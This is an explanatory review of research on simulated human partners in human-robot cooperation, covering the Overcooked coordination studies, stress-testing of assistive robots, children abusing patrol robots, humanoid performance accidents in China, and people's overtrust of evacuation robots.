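Engineers train and test many cooperative robots with simulated partners, because recording frightened or confused people beside a real robot would be slow, and deliberately frightening them would be hard to justify. A simulated partner can panic, dawdle or get in the way thousands of times without harm to anyone. How well the robots later work with people depends partly on what the simulated partners were like. Much of the evidence on this comes from a cooking game.

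### Two cooks in one kitchen

For *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built a simplified kitchen based on the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions into a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, fill a dish and serve it. Each soup earns the pair 20 points. A person at a keyboard can control one cook while a policy, called an agent, controls the other.

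The agent learns by reinforcement learning, which means trying actions and repeating those that lead to a higher score. It needs a partner for this, and in self-play the partner is a copy of itself. Let $V(\pi, \rho)$ be the average score when one cook follows policy $\pi$ and the other follows $\rho$. In effect, self-play searches for

$$\pi_{SP} = \arg\max_{\pi} V(\pi, \pi)$$

When the agent later cooks with a person, the pair's score is $V(\pi_{SP}, \pi_H)$, which played no part in the training.

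Suppose the only route between the onions and the pots is a narrow ring of floor. Two cooks who walk around it in the same direction never collide. Early in training, an agent paired with a copy of itself happens to walk one way more often, say clockwise. The copy does the same, so walking clockwise brings a higher reward, and the agent ends up with almost no experience of anyone coming the other way. It scores very well with its copy, but if people choose either direction equally often, it will meet someone head-on in half of its games.

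Self-play had worked well in Go and StarCraft, where wrong expectations about the other player matter less because an opponent's mistake usually helps the agent. Carroll and colleagues illustrate the difference between competition and cooperation with two small games. In the competitive game, the agent expects 3 points against a perfect opponent and gets 7 when the opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, it expects 8 points but gets 1 when its partner makes a different choice than it expected.

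For comparison, the researchers trained agents with a model of human play. They recorded pairs of people in five kitchens, with about 16 games in each. They used behavioural cloning on half the recordings to make a practice partner for the agents, and on the other half to make a separate partner for testing. The clones were based only on competent pairs, because the researchers discarded games in which two people scored less than roughly what one person could score alone. In the Cramped Room kitchen, that meant games below 220 points, or 11 soups.

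Self-play agents scored far lower with the test clone than with copies of themselves, and struggled even to match an agent that imitated people. Agents that had practised with a clone did much better. But the human model had to be roughly right. A planning program did well when it had an exact model of its partner, but when its model was the clone from the other half of the recordings, it often got stuck in loops and earned little or nothing.

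Sixty people then each played with one kind of agent. The clone-trained agent scored highest in three of the five kitchens and about the same as the best alternative in the other two. Overall, it scored significantly higher than the self-play agent (p = .01), but the effect was modest. The published test statistic implies that the type of agent explains about 5% of the variation in scores that remains after allowing for the kitchen and the starting position. The analysis also appears to treat each person's several games as separate observations, which would make the result look more certain than it is.

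In the ring-shaped kitchen, self-play agents kept bumping into people until the person gave way. In a kitchen with two pots, these agents used only one, and waited for someone to empty it while the person filled the other. The clone-trained agent used both pots and sometimes let the person lead. Carroll and colleagues suspect that the gap was smaller with people than with the test clone because people learned the agent's habits and worked around them. The score does not measure that effort, and a tired or frightened person may be less willing to make it.

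Some participants barely tried to cook and instead watched the agent or blocked its path, apparently to find out what would break it. Carroll and colleagues excluded 41 games in total, some for this behaviour and others because the recordings were broken. When the uncooperative games were put back, the advantage over self-play was no longer significant at the usual threshold (p = .06). The overall difference between the three kinds of agent also weakened. The paper reports p < .01 for this difference, but the accompanying test statistic corresponds to about .018. Excluding these games was reasonable for a study of cooperation, but a robot in a public place cannot avoid people who behave this way.

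### Training with a varied set of partners

Carroll and colleagues also considered whether a clumsy clone might help because it leads the agent into many different situations, whether or not it resembles a person, but they thought this unlikely. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) then used a method called Fictitious Co-Play to show that variety alone could help a great deal.

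Training begins with 32 agents that learn the game separately by self-play, each from a different random starting point. Because they never meet, some may settle on walking clockwise and others on anticlockwise. The researchers keep three saved versions of each agent: one from before training, one from the point where it earned half of its final score, and one from the end. This gives 96 partners, from beginners to experts. The researchers freeze these partners, so that they stop learning, and train a new agent with partners drawn at random from the pool:

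$$\pi_{FCP} = \arg\max_{\pi} \frac{1}{96} \sum_{i=1}^{32} \sum_{k=1}^{3} V(\pi, \rho_{i,k})$$

where $\rho_{i,k}$ is version $k$ of agent $i$. Since the partners cannot change, the new agent can raise its score only by adapting to them.

To find out which kind of variety mattered, Strouse and colleagues trained a second agent with only the 32 experts. The table shows the average number of soups per game with three kinds of test partner.

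| Test partner | Trained with all three skill levels | Trained with experts only |
|---|---|---|
| Clone of human players | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Self-play agents of mixed skill | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

Variety in the partners' skill mattered more than their number. With only four original agents, and therefore 12 partners, the method still delivered 8.4 soups with the human clone, compared with 4.7 after training with 32 experts. Increasing the number of original agents from 32 to 128 added almost nothing. Varying the partners' network designs did not help either once the pool included weaker players.

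Training with weak partners probably helps because people stand still for much of the game. Experts trained by self-play rarely stand still, so an agent trained only with them gets little practice at walking around someone in the way or doing an idle partner's share of the work. Participants noticed the difference, and one wrote that some agents seemed to know to move around them, while others got stuck until the participant stepped aside.

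In the main test, 114 people in the United States each played 20 one-minute games with a mixture of agents. They served more soups with the Fictitious Co-Play agent than with agents trained by self-play, in a population, or with a human clone (p < .001 in each case). They also preferred it, though only narrowly over the clone-trained agent (p = .047). This evidence is stronger than the 2019 evidence because each person tried several kinds of agent and the analysis allowed for differences between people. The comparison with human data was less demanding, however, because Strouse and colleagues recorded only five games per kitchen and used half of that data to train the practice partner. A larger or more varied set of human recordings might do better. They suggest combining Fictitious Co-Play with human data.

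### What all the partners had in common

The 32 original agents were all trained to maximise the same score, so they could differ in how they made soup, but none was trained to prefer a different soup. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes how this can cause failures in a kitchen with both onions and tomatoes. A person who dislikes onions may fetch only tomatoes. An agent trained by Fictitious Co-Play added onions anyway, which turned the person's tomato soup into a worthless mixture. The paper proposes adding partners with their own preferences to the training pool, even preferences that lower the official score.

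The human tests of Fictitious Co-Play could hardly have exposed this fault. Participants earned 10 cents for every soup. Their average bonus of $6.74 corresponds to about 3.4 soups per game across all partners. Paying for results encourages people to take the task seriously, but it also gives them the same goal as the agent. In a home, someone may care more about doing some of the cooking than about how much soup gets made.

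A frozen partner's policy also stays the same even after the agent has bumped into it 50 times. A person's emotional state $e$ depends partly on what the agent has just done, so they may react very differently to the fifth collision than to the first. Using a pool of partners with different habits doesn't capture this change, because each partner's habits are fixed and none of them becomes impatient.

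Later work has focused on conventions, or ways of cooperating, and on adapting during play. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained an agent, CoMeDi, on deliberately different conventions and tested it and three other agents with 25 people. In the ring-shaped kitchen, a person playing with an expert human partner averaged 3.25 points, and CoMeDi was the only agent to beat this (p = .045). In 47% of 5,000 situations from CoMeDi's games with people there, one convention was more than 50% likely. In the rest, none was, so an agent often cannot tell from a single moment which convention a person is following and needs to watch for longer.

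*CooT* (2025) aims to coordinate "in context", adapting to a partner from the current interaction without retraining. In its human study, each participant played one game with each of seven agents in each of three kitchens. This design can test how quickly an agent learns to work with a stranger, but one game is too short to show whether cooperation improves or worsens over time. The instructions also told everyone to serve as many orders as possible, so the study again did little to test how agents handle differences in what people want.

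### Ordinary movements that cause failures

An assistive robot that misjudges a movement can hit someone in the face, whereas a collision in Overcooked wastes only a second or two. In *Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier*, He, Erickson and colleagues (2023) looked for such failures before a robot meets real users. Their example is a seat-mounted robot arm that scratches an itch for the person sitting there. Only the person knows whether the itch is on the forearm or the upper arm. The robot is rewarded for scratching the right place and penalised for touching the body elsewhere.

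Testing the robot by adding random disturbances to the person's movements can easily miss failures. Suppose the robot fails only if the person keeps extending their arm for 20 steps in a row. A simulator that pushes the arm outwards or inwards at random at each step will produce 20 outward pushes in a row about once in a million attempts. A real person who wants to stretch can easily make the same movement, because they coordinate their muscles to do it.

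A worst-case search has the opposite problem, because it trains a simulated person to make the robot fail by any means. It soon finds movements that cause failures but that hardly anyone would make. Protecting the robot against these movements may make it too cautious to help real users.

He and colleagues combine the two aims in one objective, which amounts to finding

$$\max_{\rho} \; \big[ R(\pi_R, \pi_H) - R(\pi_R, \rho) \big] - \lambda\, D(\rho, \pi_H)$$

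Here $\pi_R$ is the robot's policy, $\pi_H$ is the ordinary simulated person, and $\rho$ is the altered person the search is looking for. $R$ is the reward when robot and person act together, so the term in square brackets is the reward the robot loses because of the altered person. $D$ measures how much the altered person's movements differ from ordinary ones, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that difference.

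For example, a wild swing of the arm might lower the robot's reward by 80 points and differ from ordinary movement by 10 units, while a small stretch might lower it by 50 points and differ by 2. If $\lambda$ is 1, the swing scores 80 − 10 = 70 and the stretch 50 − 2 = 48, so the search picks the swing. If $\lambda$ is 5, they score 30 and 40, so the search picks the stretch. If $\lambda$ is 30, both score below zero, so the search keeps the ordinary movement.

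To measure the difference, the researchers train a second network, a discriminator, to tell ordinary movements from altered ones. Its examples of ordinary movement are 40 simulated recordings of 15 seconds each. The naturalness score, from 0 to 1, is the share of altered movements that the discriminator classifies as ordinary. The researchers repeat the search 54 times across different values of $\lambda$ and plot naturalness against the harm to the robot's performance. The outer edge of these points, the natural-adversarial frontier, shows the worst failure found at each level of naturalness. A smaller area under it suggests a more robust robot.

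The first robot tested this way had succeeded nearly every time with the ordinary simulated person, but the search found many failures with naturalness scores between 0.4 and 0.8. In some failures across the tests, the robot hit the person's head.

He and colleagues then tested the robot with real people in virtual reality. Eight newcomers used two versions of the robot normally, and one of the researchers tried to make each version fail. The researcher found that extending an arm could send one version into an unstable spin. At every level of naturalness, the computer search had found failures at least as bad as those the people caused. However, the newcomers first watched three examples of the expected movement and were asked to do something similar in their own way, so they were not free to fidget, doze or lose their temper.

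The researchers also compared four ways of training the robot. The baseline was plain reinforcement learning with one simulated person. The second method used three different simulated people. The third, called PALM, trained on more varied movements and learned a compact description of each person. For the fourth, He and colleagues continued the baseline's training, using failures from their own search 15% of the time.

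| Training | Area under the frontier (lower is better) | Success in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| One simulated person | 0.630 | 100% |
| Three simulated people | 0.584 | 83% |
| PALM | 0.668 | 95% |
| One person, plus failures from the search | 0.473 | 100% |

Continued training on the failures reduced the area by a quarter without reducing ordinary success. The two methods based on varied partners did worse than the cooking game might suggest. Training with three simulated people made the robot slightly more robust but less useful, and PALM did worse than the baseline on both measures, although the paper's text describes both methods as improving robustness. Small differences in area may be noise, since two policies that differed only in their random starting point also produced different frontiers. Continued training on the failures also had an advantage in the comparison, because it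 was tested with the same search that supplied its extra training data. The experiments covered one task with two possible itches, so they are better evidence for the method than for any claim about assistive robots in general.

The method's weak point is its definition of natural movement. Fifteen people broadly agreed with the discriminator about which movements resembled the examples, but those examples came from one simulated person who had learned to move by cooperating with a robot. A real patient with a tremor might look unnatural by this standard and appear on the same side of the chart as the saboteur, where an engineer could wrongly dismiss the patient's movements as unrealistic. He and colleagues recommend using recordings of real people, and ten minutes of movement is not much to collect. For an assistive robot, the recordings would have to come from the people who need assistance.

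### A partner of many sizes and speeds

Another way to vary a simulated partner is to change a few measurable qualities in regular steps. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Whole-Body Human-Humanoid Interaction from Human-Human Demonstrations*, did this for a humanoid robot about 1.3 metres tall. They took 6.9 hours of recordings of two people interacting and converted one person's movements into the robot's, keeping the places where their bodies touched. The robot learned from these recordings to hug, shake hands, high-five, wave, bow and blow a kiss.

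The researchers then varied the simulated partner's size and speed from 0.8 to 1.2 times normal. A partner normally 1.7 metres tall would range from 1.36 to 2.04 metres. The table shows success rates for the middle and edges of the grid of sizes and speeds, averaged over all six interactions.

| Partner's size | Speed 0.8 | Speed 1.0 | Speed 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 64.3% | 68.3% | 63.5% |
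| 1.0 | 70.6% | 75.4% | 71.4% |
| 1.2 | 64.3% | 65.1% | 62.7% |

The robot's success rate peaked at 75.4% and fell to 62.7% with the largest and fastest partner. These percentages fit a test of 126 interactions, which would mean 95 successes at the peak and 79 with that partner. Size mattered more than speed. A large partner's hands and shoulders are in awkward places for a short robot.

The decline is gradual, as Huang and colleagues emphasise, but the average combines easy and difficult tasks. With a normal partner, the robot succeeded in every hug, 61.3% of handshakes and only 40.7% of high-fives. The tests for success were also generous, since hands could count as touching when they were up to 30 centimetres apart in a handshake and up to 40 in a high-five. The researchers chose these limits to match the judgements of three people on 50 sequences, but a robot can pass without being able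 to grip a hand. All the figures come from simulation, and the trials on a real robot showed only that it could perform the movements.

### Tremor, pain and agitation

The grid changes how large and how fast a movement is, but every partner still makes the same movement. If $x(t)$ is the position of a hand relative to the body in the original recording, the grid roughly replaces it with

$$x'(t) = k\,x(vt)$$

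where $k$ is the size of the body and $v$ the speed. This may be a fair description of a tall, brisk person. Someone who takes twice as long as usual to raise an arm has a $v$ of 0.5, which is already far outside the range tested.

A tremor adds a movement that no choice of $k$ and $v$ can produce, roughly $A\sin(2\pi f t)$ for a hand that shakes $f$ times a second over a distance $A$ to each side. The robot makes a new plan five times a second, so a hand shaking at that rate goes through a whole cycle between plans. The robot might learn to aim for the middle of the movement, but the grid does not test this. With a 30-centimetre limit for contact, a tremor of a few centimetres might hardly change the measured success rate, even if it made a real handshake uncomfortable. The frontier method could miss a tremor too, because its discriminator has no memory and evaluates one moment at a time,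 when the hand can appear to be in an ordinary position.

Pain can change the path of a movement as well as its speed. A person with a sore shoulder may stop halfway, lean forward to make up the distance or offer the other hand. Huang and colleagues kept only recordings with a clear beginning, middle and end, and excluded motions that looked unnatural. This selection makes sense for teaching a robot what a handshake is, but it probably removes the hesitant and abandoned handshakes from which the robot could learn when to stop. HARP-Bench's scripted avatars have a similar limitation.

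Agitation can change what a person is trying to do, but the humanoid does not have to judge whether anyone wants a hug, because a written command tells it which interaction to perform. One way for a hug to count as successful in the simulation is for the person's hands to be close enough to the robot's torso for three consecutive frames, or 0.06 seconds. Someone pushing the robot away with both hands on its chest could meet that condition.

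## Children around robots in shopping centres and at public shows

Some people in shopping centres, many of them children, block robots on purpose, as some players did in the 2019 Overcooked study.

### A robot on patrol in Osaka

IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System* describes two studies that Japanese researchers presented in 2015. The researchers sent a remotely operated robot, Robovie 2, to patrol a shopping complex in Osaka. When someone stood in its way, the robot politely asked the person to step aside, and if that did not work, it went the opposite way. Some children, particularly in unsupervised groups, began to block it on purpose. They often became rough, kicking, punching and shaking the robot. One child called it an idiot eight times, and a couple of times a child hit its head with a bottle.

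The researchers also asked children why they had abused the robot, and over 13 days obtained usable interviews from 23 children aged five to nine whose abuse had included physical contact. Most were curious about how the robot would react or enjoyed what they were doing. According to IEEE Spectrum, 74% described the robot as human-like and only 13% as machine-like, which would be 17 and 3 of the 23. Half thought their behaviour was stressful or painful for the robot, though with so small a sample the true share among such children could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%.

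Most of these children hit the robot even though they found it lifelike, a quality that a designer might hope would make children gentler. This doesn't show that its lifelike appearance provoked them, because only children who had attacked the robot were interviewed. Those who walked past may have found it just as human-like.

### Why giving way can prolong the game

Many navigation systems treat people as walkers with somewhere to go. In the social force model, a walker behaves as if a destination pulled them forward and other people pushed them away. In its simplest form,

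$$\frac{d\mathbf{v}}{dt} = \frac{\mathbf{v}_0 - \mathbf{v}}{\tau} + \mathbf{f}$$

where $\mathbf{v}$ is the walker's current velocity, $\mathbf{v}_0$ is the velocity that would take them comfortably to their destination, $\tau$ is roughly how long they need to get back to it, and $\mathbf{f}$ is the push from everyone nearby, including the robot. Shiomi, Zanlungo and colleagues (2014) built a version of this model into a mobile robot and tested it in two-hour field trials. Pedestrians found the robot comfortable to be near, and it navigated more safely than with traditional methods. As a human model for shoppers, this one works well.

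Neither part of the equation describes a child who wants to stop the robot. The child's destination is wherever the robot is about to go, so it moves whenever the robot changes course. $\mathbf{f}$ points the wrong way, because the robot attracts the child. If the robot swerves half a metre to the left to get past a shopper, the shopper moves half a metre to the right, which opens a gap of a metre between their paths. A child who is playing moves half a metre to the left instead, so no gap opens, and the same thing happens if the robot swerves again.

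The simulated pedestrians of Santjoko and colleagues, described in the first section, either made allowance for the robot or ignored it. The child fits neither type, since the child watches the robot closely to get in its way. A robot whose model of people includes only those two types could mistake this attention for a sign that the child will move aside. Repeated failed swerves should instead lower the robot's confidence in that model, as a later section explains.

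Politeness may make matters worse. If children block the robot to see its reaction, then a spoken request followed by a turn is a reward, and the turn also gives them a new path to block. Let $r$ be the probability that a child blocks the robot again after seeing it react. If $r$ stays the same, the average number of blocks is

$$1 + r + r^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - r}$$

The robot gets away after an average of two blocks when $r$ is 0.5 and ten when $r$ is 0.9. These values of $r$ are invented, and the interviews only make the explanation plausible. Confirming it would require comparing a robot that gives way with one that does nothing interesting when a child blocks it.

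### How other children make it worse

Whether a child joins in also depends on what other children are doing. In *Process of Escalating Robot Abuse in Children*, Yamada, Kanda and Tomita (2023) followed nine children from their first encounter with a robot to serious abuse of it, and identified four stages: approach, mild abuse, physical abuse and severe abuse.

The researchers then checked this sequence against 12 hours of data on 522 children who visited the area. Children were more likely to approach the robot when other children were there, and more likely to start mild or physical abuse when another child was already doing the same. A second analysis covered 40 hours of data, in which 363 children physically abused the robot, or about nine an hour. Among these children, abuse was more likely to become severe when children acted together and when others encouraged them.

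These are correlations, and groups of friends who had come looking for rough play would produce the same pattern even if nobody influenced anybody. But the numbers are large enough to show that a model of human behaviour that considers each child alone leaves out something important, since the same child may walk past the robot alone and kick it ten minutes later among friends.

### Escaping towards adults

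Once several children have joined in, they are hard to stop, so the Osaka researchers tried to get the robot away earlier. First they used their observations to build a statistical model of when abuse happens. Its inputs were how long the robot had been interacting with someone, how many people were nearby, and whether those people were taller or shorter than 1.4 metres. Height stood in for age, which mattered because abuse happened mostly when children were in groups with no adults near.

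The second part was a simulator of how pedestrians move, which the robot used to estimate the chance of abuse before any had begun. When the risk was high, the robot changed course towards a busier area or a taller person, so that an adult would be close enough to step in.

An invented example shows how the robot uses the simulation and the statistical model together. Three children have been standing around the robot for a minute. If the robot stays, the simulation predicts that they will still be there a minute later, and the statistical model estimates a 30% chance of abuse. If it heads for an empty corridor, the simulated children follow and the chance rises to 40%. If it heads for a café entrance where several adults are queuing, the chance falls to 5%, so the robot goes there. A planner that only avoided collisions would have chosen the empty corridor.

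In a real shopping centre, the planner reduced the number of abuse cases. But *Expressing Anger with Robot for Tackling the Onset of Robot Abuse* (Nishiwaki, Brščić and Kanda, 2024) points out that the robot had to interrupt its task to escape, so the children still disrupted its work. A robot that hands out leaflets beside a toy shop would have to leave its best spot at the busiest time. A count of abuse cases does not include this loss, so a robot could score well on it while getting little work done.

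The height rule also affects people who have done nothing to the robot. A person in a wheelchair is usually below 1.4 metres, and so is a lost child who wants directions. A robot that tends to move away from short people will serve both badly.

The planner also relies on adults being safe to approach and willing to intervene, which may not be the case everywhere. Some adults may be reluctant to correct a stranger's child, and others attack robots themselves. Yamada and colleagues cite news reports of two drunk men arrested for attacking robots, one in Japan in 2015, reportedly in a fit of rage, and one in California in 2017. Vandals, apparently adults, also wrecked hitchBOT, a Canadian robot that had hitchhiked thousands of miles. These isolated incidents don't show how common such attacks are, but fleeing towards tall people would not protect a robot from any of them.

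### Displays of anger

Nishiwaki and colleagues looked for a way to make a child stop abusing a robot without moving the robot away. Earlier attempts to arouse pity or use strong or polite words had not worked well. The researchers showed ten members of their laboratory videos of real abuse and asked how they would behave in the robot's place. They used the answers to design three displays of anger. In "furious" anger, the robot speaks louder, faster and at a higher pitch, turns from side to side and swings its right arm as if to shake the child off. In "quiet" anger, it looks down and speaks in a lower voice. In "scolding" anger, it lectures the child in words that are deliberately a little too difficult.

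A number $\eta$ between 0 and 100 controls how strong the display is. After $t$ seconds it becomes

$$\eta_{\text{new}} = \begin{cases} \min(100,\ \eta + 2t) & \text{if someone is blocking the robot} \\ \max(0,\ \eta - 0.5t) & \text{if not} \end{cases}$$

The robot behaves normally when $\eta$ is below 65, shows mild anger from 65 to 95, and shows strong anger above 95. If $\eta$ starts at zero, a child has to block the robot continuously for 32.5 seconds to see mild anger and 47.5 seconds to see strong anger. Because $\eta$ rises four times as fast as it falls, a child who blocks the robot for more than a fifth of the time will eventually make it show anger.

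In a laboratory experiment with children, the furious display reduced how often they blocked the robot, but the other two displays did not. This result is useful for the situation the researchers had in mind, one child at the start of the process. It may not apply to a group in a shopping centre, where shouting and a swinging arm could be the reaction the children were hoping for.

The formula also measures only how long someone blocks the robot, not why. It treats a small child who has frozen in front of the robot out of fear the same as a child who is playing. After 47.5 seconds the robot would shout at both, and the frightened child might find it even harder to move. Swinging an arm beside a child is also risky in itself.

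Nishiwaki and colleagues acknowledge that some people may object to any robot that shows anger towards humans. A recent case outside the laboratory suggests why. OECD's *China Showcases AI-Powered Humanoid Robots for Security and Policing* (2026), a page of the organisation's AI incident monitor, mentions a robot store attendant that reacted aggressively when a person pushed it. The page's summary is labelled as AI-generated, so the case is worth investigating but is weak evidence by itself.

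### The kick in Urumqi

At public shows, a robot can injure a child who isn't trying to obstruct it. On 1 June 2026, Children's Day in China, a humanoid robot was performing martial arts at an amusement park in the botanical garden of Urumqi, Xinjiang. *宇树科技︱机械人新疆「卖武」失手 Side Kick踢低男童︱有片* (2026), a Hong Kong news report from 星岛头条, describes how the robot kept moving forward as it punched and kicked, then turned and kicked a boy of about six in the stomach. He doubled over in pain, and another boy pulled him out of reach. The report identifies the robot as a G1, made by the Chinese company Unitree.

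Accounts differ on who or what controlled the robot. In *有片｜新疆男童遭機械人踢中捂腹蹲地*, for the Hong Kong site HK01, 林 reports that the boy's parent said the person in charge of the park was operating it. Lim (2026), in *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach*, describes such shows as events where robots perform pre-programmed moves. Both can be true, because a person with a remote control can choose when the robot kicks while a stored routine determines how the leg moves. This is the most likely explanation, but it does not establish whether the operator triggered that particular kick or the robot was partway through a longer sequence. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, lists the cause as not established.

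The reports also disagree about what the robot did just after the collision. 星岛头条 reports that it stopped at once and backed away. enikos.gr's *Βίντεο*, a Greek report that draws on the New York Post, says that it lost its balance, took a few steps back and then continued its routine. If it did continue, neither the robot nor the operator responded to the collision.

The boy was not seriously hurt, according to his parent, who reported the incident to the police. The parent was angry that staff had not reacted and that another family had to provide the evidence. The park later posted videos of the robot wearing a sign around its neck that blamed its master, Zhang Sanfeng, the legendary founder of tai chi. The park also advertised all-day martial-arts shows in that post, according to *中國兒童節驚魂！機器人武術表演「飛踢」 男童蜷縮倒地畫面曝光* (2026) in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報. When the Chinese newspaper Dahe Daily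 called the park, someone hung up. The district's culture and tourism office referred the reporters to the city's parks bureau, where staff said the person responsible was busy.

This kick has not been shown to be a failure of learning. A stored routine that does not sense bystanders contains no prediction of what a child will do, so it has no model of people that could be wrong. Lim notes that robots like the G1 are still poor at recognising and avoiding sudden changes around them. Training on more recordings of excited children would not have helped, because the robot was not using its sensors to look for children. The organisers made the assumption about people when they let the show go ahead without a barrier, although children were standing within reach of the robot's feet.

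### Barriers, operators and stop buttons

China Newsweek's (中国新闻周刊) *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应* (2026) describes two cases similar to the one in Urumqi. In November 2025, a robot at a science museum in Xiangyang kicked a five-year-old girl in the face. She lost four teeth and needed three stitches. The museum said the robot's operator had misjudged the safe distance and made an error at the controls, and one of its managers said the operator was still in training. The company that ran the show confirmed the robot came from Unitree. OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026) records a settlement between the family and the museum's operator. In the second case, in February 2026, a humanoid about 1.6 metres tall left its planned path at a shopping plaza in Chengdu and knocked over and bruised an elderly person.

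The stated cause was an operator's error in Xiangyang and a robot straying from its path in Chengdu, but all three shows lacked a simple precaution, a physical barrier. Press reports are not enough to estimate how often such accidents happen, because nobody reports the shows that go well.

How far away should the audience be? Suppose the robot's foot reaches 0.7 metres, the robot can drift 1 metre forward during its routine, a child can run at 2 metres a second, and the operator needs a second to notice the child and press the stop button. The minimum distance is then

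$$0.7 + 1 + 2 \times 1 = 3.7 \text{ metres}$$

A child who leans in to watch from one metre away is already too close, however alert the operator is. The calculation also holds only if the drift has a limit, but the robot in Chengdu walked out of its performing area. A line on the floor is useless against a robot that does this, so the show needs a solid barrier or a robot that stops by itself when it leaves its area.

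An amusement park manager told 中国新闻周刊 that four trained operators run his park's robots, each show has a safety officer as well as an operator, and staff move the crowd back before any large movement. He said the robots make no big or fast movements while they interact with children. These rules would have addressed the main danger in Urumqi, and they require no machine learning. TVB News' *China robot attack on a boy mid-show* (2026) reports calls for buffer zones in Hong Kong, where legislators discussed regulating such robots after the kick.

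But the manager also said that the industry has no common standard, so operators don't know what counts as safe enough, and safety depends on their own discipline. One leading manufacturer's humanoid cost 99,000 yuan in 2025, and prices are still falling. He said anyone who can afford a robot can put on a show, because learning to work the remote control takes no experience.

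## People following a robot in a simulated fire

An evacuation robot leads people to a safe exit or points the way, so its designers have to assume something about how far people will trust it. In a burning building, people may follow a robot that isn't working properly. An experiment at Georgia Tech, an American university, suggested that people may do this when there is smoke in the air even if they have just seen the robot get lost.

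### Smoke in the hallway

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, had a robot lead 26 people to a meeting room and made it guide half of them badly. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the procedure. A hidden researcher steered the robot, which was labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side. On the bad runs, it went into the wrong room and circled twice before it reached the right one. The participants then answered a survey about robots and read a magazine article with the door closed. Meanwhile, artificial smoke filled the hallway they had come through and set off an alarm. When they opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, now lit in red and pointing with white arms to an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs marked the doorway they had come in through.

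All 26 participants followed the robot. Only 13 of them had seen it get lost, so the true share of people who would follow it after seeing that could be as low as 75%, but the researchers had expected many to ignore it. People in emergencies sometimes pass a nearby emergency exit and head for the entrance they know, according to Georgia Tech Research Institute, but nobody in this experiment did.

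Sixteen more people took part in exploratory tests. For several participants, the robot stopped on the way to the meeting room, and an experimenter told them it had broken down. In another test, the robot pointed during the emergency to a dark room blocked by furniture. Most people in that test did not leave the way they had come in, and some went towards the dark room. R&D World reports Robinette's totals for all 42 participants: 37 followed the robot, two waited beside it for instructions and three used the marked exit. Since all 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, 11 of the other 16 must have done so.

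Robinette and colleagues call this overtrust, or trusting a machine more than its reliability justifies. But in the main experiment the robot pointed to a real exit, so everyone who followed it would have got out. The evidence that people follow plainly bad directions comes only from a few people in the exploratory tests.

### The same failures in a maze

The group's online experiments had given a different result. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) asked people to find their way out of a maze-like virtual office. Before each of two rounds, participants chose whether to have a robot guide them. The robot went straight to the exit, wandered for about 90 seconds before finding it, or led the person to a corner with no exit and stopped. One version of the game offered a bonus of up to a dollar for speed. In the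 other, participants had 60 seconds to "survive" and were asked to act as they would in a real emergency.

| Participants who chose the robot | Bonus version | Emergency version |
|---|---|---|
| In the first round | 85% of 106 | 70% of 129 |
| Again, after it had guided them well | 25 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Again, after it had guided them badly | 42 of 60 | 31 of 60 |

When survival was at stake in the simulation, fewer people chose the robot at first, and more gave up on it after one failure. Many said they did not want to trust a machine with their life. Of the 31 who went back to a failed robot in the emergency version, 13 gave curiosity as a reason, but few people would act on curiosity in a real fire.

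The failures also had to be obvious. In pilot tests, the researchers tried a robot that searched everywhere except where the exit was, and some people followed it for more than 15 minutes. They dropped this version because participants took too long to realise anything was wrong.

### Later experiments

The largest recent test is a virtual reality study of 298 students, led by Colin Holbrook and Tyler Marghetis at the University of California, Merced. A robot showed each student around a building, lost its way twice and admitted its mistakes. Then a fire or a shooting began. For the fire, the researchers added a smell of smoke and a heater. According to a Russian news report, Подмосковье сегодня's *За роботом хоть в огонь*, 59% of those who received dangerous directions followed them. A Korean report by 홍 (2026), *화재 속 로봇 말에 5명 중 3명, 비상구 외면하고 불길속으로 향했다*, adds that they passed an emergency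 exit as they did so. When the researchers switched the robot off, students looked for safety by themselves, so the robot affected where people went.

With a sample this size, the margin of error is about six or seven points either way, so the gap between 59% and Georgia Tech's 100% is too large to be due to chance. The headset is probably not the main reason for the gap. *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (2025) repeated a physical evacuation experiment in virtual reality, with an analysis plan registered beforehand. A fire alarm sounded while participants were reading, and a robot tried to lead them past nearby, familiar exits to a distant one. Participants' choice of exit, evacuation time and trust in the robot closely matched those in the real building. The Merced robot's directions were more dangerous than those in Georgia Tech's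 main experiment, which may explain more of the gap.

According to the reports, every student in the Merced study saw the robot make mistakes, so the 59% does not measure how many people the mistakes put off. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) describes an older screen-based experiment that compared two kinds of guidance. It gives the share of participants who followed a robot that led them all the way to the exit, and the share who followed when several robots each pointed them on to the next.

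| What the participant had seen | One robot leads all the way | Robots point to the next |
|---|---|---|
| No mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| An earlier mistake, no crowd | 60% | 19% |
| No mistake, a crowd running the other way | 45% | 2% |
| An earlier mistake and a crowd | under 12% | 3% |

An earlier mistake by the guiding robot reduced the share of people who followed it by 15 points when nobody else was around, and by more than 30 when a crowd offered an alternative. Crowds also matter in physical tests. In the only evacuation experiment with a physical robot that Wagner knew of from another group, about 12% of the evacuees followed the robot. *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) found in a simulation that a robot's explanations can offset some of the crowd's influence. However, an explanation may be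 just as persuasive when the robot is wrong.

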